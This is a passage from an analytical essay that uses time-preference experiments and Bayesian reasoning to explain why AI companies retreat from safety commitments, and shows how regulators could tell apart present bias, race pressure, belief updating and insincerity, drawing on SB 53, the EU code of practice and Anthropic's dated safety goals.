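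The price-based method described earlier deals with much of this. *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) followed 100 people for seven weeks. Participants chose how many transcription tasks they would do at various wages, both immediately and on several future dates. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate than for any future date. This gave an estimated β of 0.83, meaning that they valued the wage 17% less when the work was immediate. The number of tasks fell by less than 17% because each additional task is more tiresome, so doing slightly fewer was enough to make the last one worth the discounted pay.

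The comparison with "any future date" supports the β model. If people had just wanted more time to prepare, we would expect them to accept more work the further away it was.

Participants also predicted how much work they would choose to do when the day came, and they overestimated it. Augenblick and Rabin estimate that people understood only 9–18% of their own bias. Their true β was 0.83, but they acted as if they believed it was about 0.97 or 0.98. In a 2026 experiment by Claudia Cerrone and her colleagues, however, participants did 14% fewer tasks when the work was immediate and had predicted a drop of 10%, so they foresaw most of the drop. Evidence from individuals therefore doesn't settle whether a present-biased company would know about its bias.

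None of these experiments tested ministers or executives. Jackson and Yariv's planners came closest, but they never had to carry out a plan. The experiments' designs are more useful here than their numbers, because a β of 0.83 for transcription can't be used as an estimate of a board's β for a six-month pause.

### Eight offers to a company

Suppose a regulator offers a company a slowdown that it can accept or refuse. The regulator can make eight different offers by varying three things: whether the slowdown begins now or in a year, whether it binds the company alone or its rivals too, and whether it is voluntary or enforced.

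The table shows what five of them are worth to the company, using the first section's numbers. An insincere company also gets approval worth 0.5 for accepting. For simplicity, the other companies ignore approval and accept only what they expect to carry out.

| Offer | Present bias (β = 0.7) | Race pressure (κ = 0.7 if alone) | Belief updating (p now 0.07) | Insincerity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now, alone, enforced | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
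| Now, with rivals, enforced | −1 | 2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| In a year, alone, enforced | 1.4 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| In a year, with rivals, enforced | 1.4 | 2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| In a year, alone, voluntary | 1.4 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| What turns a refusal into acceptance | A later date, until that date arrives | Binding the rivals | A higher estimate of the risk | A later date without enforcement |

All four companies refuse to slow down alone and immediately, but they differ in what would change their minds. The present-biased company agrees to any slowdown that starts in a year, but refuses again when the year is up if nobody enforces the agreement.

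Offering an enforced slowdown in a year separates a present-biased company, which should accept, from an insincere one, which should refuse. A naive present-biased company expects to go through with the slowdown anyway, so enforcement makes no difference to it. A company that knows about its bias should prefer the enforced version.

A company's response to a voluntary limit that also covers its rivals depends on whether it trusts them to comply, as in the earlier game between two companies. A company that accepts an enforced limit on everyone but refuses a voluntary one may therefore care about the danger but doubt that its competitors would keep their word.

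A company whose risk estimate has fallen would refuse all five offers, and so would a company that never cared about the danger and was honest about it. To tell them apart, the regulator needs to know how large the company thought the risk was when it made its promise and when it withdrew the promise.

### How much danger would be enough?

Halevy found the amount of money at which each student switched. A regulator could instead ask a company how high independent testers' estimate of the chance of disaster, p, would have to be before the company accepted an enforced slowdown. Because the question uses the testers' estimate, changes in the company's own estimate shouldn't affect the answer.

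| Company | Now, alone | In a year, alone | Now, with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief updating | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Present bias, β = 0.7 | 0.114 | 0.08 | 0.114 |
| Race pressure, κ = 0.7 if alone | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.08 |
| Present bias and race pressure together | 0.163 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Insincerity | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.114 |

These figures leave out the small reward for approval. The company that changed its beliefs still has the same threshold. It refuses because its estimate is now 0.07, and it would accept if the testers convinced it that the correct estimate was 0.09.

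The ratios between the answers give the size of each effect. Dividing the threshold for a slowdown in a year by the threshold for one now gives β, which here is 0.08/0.114, or about 0.7. Dividing the threshold with rivals by the threshold without them gives κ. This works even when both effects are present, as in the fourth row.

All the answers in the table come from a single day, so they can only test stationarity. The regulator has to come back after a year and ask again about the slowdown that is now due. If present bias is the only problem, the company's threshold for that slowdown will have risen from 0.08 to 0.114, the threshold it gave for an immediate slowdown the year before. Suppose instead that the company gave 0.08 for both dates on the first day and 0.114 a year later. It was not present-biased on the first day, so something must have changed during the year. Perhaps the cost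 rose from 8 to 11.4 because a customer threatened to leave. This company is like the students whose preferences were stationary but who changed their minds anyway.

### Good reasons to prefer later

A company might want to wait because it expects to learn something. Suppose p is 0.10 because there is a 20% chance that the models are dangerous and, if they are, a 50% chance of disaster. Otherwise they are harmless. A study due in a year will show whether they are dangerous. Slowing down now is worth 10 − 8 = 2. Waiting for the study and slowing down only if the models are dangerous is worth 0.2 × (50 − 8) = 8.4, if the delay doesn't reduce the benefit of slowing down. An unbiased company would wait unless the delay destroyed more than 64% of that benefit.

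Enforcement helps here too. If the slowdown will take effect in a year whatever the study finds, the company gains nothing from the study. An unbiased company then values the later slowdown at 2, the same as an immediate one, so it has no reason to prefer waiting. A present-biased company would still prefer to wait, because it values the later slowdown at 1.4 and the immediate one at −1.

Preparation is another good reason for delay. With a year's notice, a company can hire security engineers and finish the training run it has already paid for, which makes the slowdown cheaper. To check for this, the regulator can add an offer that starts in two years. Under present bias, the company's threshold should fall when the start moves from now to next year, then stay the same when it moves to two years. If preparation is the reason, the threshold should probably fall again for the two-year offer,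 at least when the preparation takes more than a year.

### Answers that cost nothing

Since a company knows why a regulator is asking, it may say it would accept a limit on every company because it expects that none will ever be imposed, or it may exaggerate its fear of rivals to get them regulated. Even a company that means well, but hasn't faced the real decision, can answer a survey without giving anything up.

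Halevy carried out a random selection of his students' choices so that their answers would have real consequences. A government could hardly use this method to decide whether to halt an industry, and the method may also hide present bias. Reddinger (2025) had people divide work between dates and varied the chance that a given decision would count. The average β was 0.895 when that chance was 10%, as in earlier experiments, and 0.281 when people knew the decision would count.

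In the running example, a β of 0.895 makes the benefit of an immediate slowdown worth 8.95, which is enough to accept a cost of 8. With a β of 0.281, the benefit is worth only 2.81. An executive who thinks a proposal has one chance in ten of becoming law might honestly support an immediate slowdown, then resist it once it had the votes. Outsiders could easily mistake this for insincerity. Reddinger's certain condition gives a much lower β than Augenblick and Rabin found, so I would want the result replicated before relying on its size. Even so, the direction of the effect is a good reason to distrust hypothetical questions.

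A better offer would take effect automatically. For example, each company could sign a contract that came into force only when all its named rivals had signed. Signing would create a real chance of having to slow down, and that chance would grow with every signature. The last company to sign would know that its signature would bring the contract into force.

### Finding a stable price

A government could try to measure a company's β by asking how much money it would want for a pause, as Augenblick and Rabin did for transcription. Suppose the company wants $8 billion when asked a year before the pause and $10 billion when asked on the day it starts, with payment several years later in both cases. If later money kept its value between the two dates, β would be 0.8.

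But the company may learn during that year that money will be less useful to it than it thought, perhaps because chips have become so scarce that a billion dollars will buy a fifth less computing power than expected. An unbiased company would then raise its price from $8 billion to $10 billion too. If the company instead learns that money will be more useful than it thought, a real bias could go undetected.

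Strack and Taubinsky think Augenblick and Rabin's experiment plausibly avoids this problem. A transcriber's later wages are worth about the same whatever happens to transcription in the next few weeks. But for an AI company, the value of money in 2030 depends heavily on how AI develops, which also determines whether a slowdown is worthwhile. Computing power and shares in the company have the same problem.

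The method might still work for small decisions over a few weeks. A company could ask its managers how much of next quarter's budget they would want in return for lending engineers to a safety audit, first a month before the audit and again that morning. Repeating this across dozens of audits would average out surprises about the work. But the test would measure how managers treat safety chores, which could be quite different from how a board treats a long pause.

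### What one answer would be worth

Suppose, despite all this, that a company receives a credible offer of an immediate, enforced limit on itself and all its rivals, and accepts. The probabilities below are invented. They are less extreme than the predictions in the table of offers because real companies may have a mild bias, distrust the enforcement or misjudge the cost.

| Explanation for the earlier retreat | Probability before the offer | Chance of accepting | Probability after acceptance | Probability after refusal |
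|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race pressure | 25% | 0.8 | 57% | 8% |
| Present bias | 25% | 0.3 | 21% | 27% |
| Belief updating | 25% | 0.2 | 14% | 31% |
| Insincerity | 25% | 0.1 | 7% | 35% |

The four explanations started out equally likely, so this answer raises the probability of race pressure from 25% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1), or about 57%. That is a large change for one answer, but it leaves a 43% chance that something else caused the retreat. A refusal would nearly rule out race pressure and do little to separate the other three explanations.

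The result is sensitive to both the likelihoods and the starting probabilities. An insincere company that doubts the limit will ever take effect might accept half the time, which would lower the probability of race pressure to 44% and raise that of insincerity to 28%. Someone who started with 10% on race pressure and 30% on each of the other explanations would end with 31% on race pressure.

A second offer could help more than arguing about the first. Suppose the company also accepts an enforced slowdown that starts in a year and binds only that company, and that the chance of this is 0.7 under present bias, 0.2 under race pressure, 0.2 under updating and 0.1 under insincerity. Multiplying each by the matching likelihood for the first offer gives 0.21, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01. Present bias is now the most likely explanation at 50%, followed by race pressure at 38%. But accepting both offers is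 unlikely under any single explanation, so the company may have a little of each problem, which the calculation can't show because it assumes only one cause.

### Reasons on a deadline

Some laws and policies already require companies to write down their reasons, forecasts and risk estimates at the time, when they have less opportunity to make their account look better. Researchers can use these records without waiting for a regulator to make eight offers.

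The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish any material change to their safety frameworks within 30 days, with a justification. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could therefore be breaking the law if it says it weakened its framework because risk had fallen while its own staff were reporting higher risk.

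The staff's view should be on record too. The law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. An official could compare these summaries with the published justifications to check whether the estimated risk fell before the company relaxed its rules. The public can't do this, because the law exempts the summaries from public records requests. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law firm ZwillGen points out that it leaves out the annual outside audits that SB 1047 would have required.

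The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, is more useful still. It tells companies to estimate when they will have a model that passes the next danger threshold, and to justify the estimate, which can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Companies also have to log how and why they change their frameworks, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the updated framework within five business days of confirming a change.

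When Anthropic or OpenAI dropped a safeguard, outsiders had to guess when it would have come due. The AI Office could instead compare each change with the forecast the company had made beforehand. If companies mostly weaken safeguards they expect to need within months, and leave more distant ones alone, present bias becomes a more likely explanation. Pressure from rivals near a release could produce the same pattern, so the AI Office would also need to check whether it held when that pressure was low.

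The code also requires estimates of the probability and severity of harm, but a company may express them in words such as "moderate" or "critical". A fall in p from 0.10 to 0.07 would cancel the slowdown in the example, yet the model could easily be rated "moderate" throughout. The belief-movement test also needs numbers. The Commission could ask for more precise estimates once its powers to request information and gain access to models begin in August 2026, a date given in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

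### Goals with dates, and what happened to them

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) comes closest to a public experiment with repeated deadlines. The company logs every change, and its *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording and target dates, so readers can check whether the company has quietly made a goal easier.

| Goal | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First phase of research into extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September; "broadly achieved", according to an October update |
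| Automated search for ways around its safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
| Checks that models follow Anthropic's constitution | – | Retired in October 2026, partly unfinished |
| Proposal on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Not yet due |

Anthropic announced the postponement ten days before the deadline, as a procrastinator would. It said it was moving the resources to a broad programme of ordinary security improvements, now due in July 2027. If so, the effort went to other safety work rather than to products. The naive procrastinator in the first section would have postponed the goal a second time, but Anthropic didn't. It only partly succeeded, though. It built prototypes of isolated computer systems without matching physical security, and it graded its own work.

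The search for weaknesses is a clearer success. Anthropic's automated system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, and the company finished nearly three months early. It had less success with the goal on its constitution, the document that describes how its models should behave. The company said it had tested its arguments for the models' good behaviour less extensively than it intended. It retired the goal without a replacement while it considered which alignment goals work best. Retiring the goal could be sensible learning or a convenient way to drop unfinished work. A dated forecast of the goal's difficulty might have shown which.

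The proposal on the pace of AI development is the goal most closely related to slowdowns, but its deadline will test very little. Anthropic has promised to publish either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one, and a present-biased or insincere company could do either. A goal that required Anthropic to hold back a model on a fixed date would be far more informative.

Anthropic's Risk Reports could help link the dates of changes to the reasons for them. Version 3.0 of the policy requires each report to explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and to describe any notable changes to its safeguards since the last report. Because the reports are regular, any change will fall between two assessments. If the company drops a safeguard after its estimate of the risk has fallen, that supports belief updating, but if the estimate hasn't moved and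 the company has become more worried about a competitor, that supports race pressure. The evidence would be stronger if the company recorded its estimates before its managers knew what those estimates would require them to do.

### Bills that change one thing at a time

Companies' positions on bills could provide the missing comparison between near and distant slowdowns. Past lobbying is hard to interpret because the bills differed in many ways. Amendments to a single bill are more useful, since a legislature may change the start date, add penalties and extend the bill to foreign competitors at separate times.

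If a company opposes a bill that would take effect in three months but supports the same bill when lawmakers change the start date to two years away, that would suggest present bias, though the company may just need time to comply. If it supports the bill when lawmakers extend it to all its rivals, competition is the more likely explanation. If it withdraws its support when lawmakers add fines, it may be insincere, or it may be sincere but have lawyers who worry about the fines.

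Researchers would need the company's letters on each version of the bill, including private ones, and would need to watch what happened as the start date approached. If a company backed a two-year delay and then asked for two more years, with no new information or competitor to cite, its behaviour would look very much like present bias. An insincere company might do the same, unless it had supported penalties for missing the original date.
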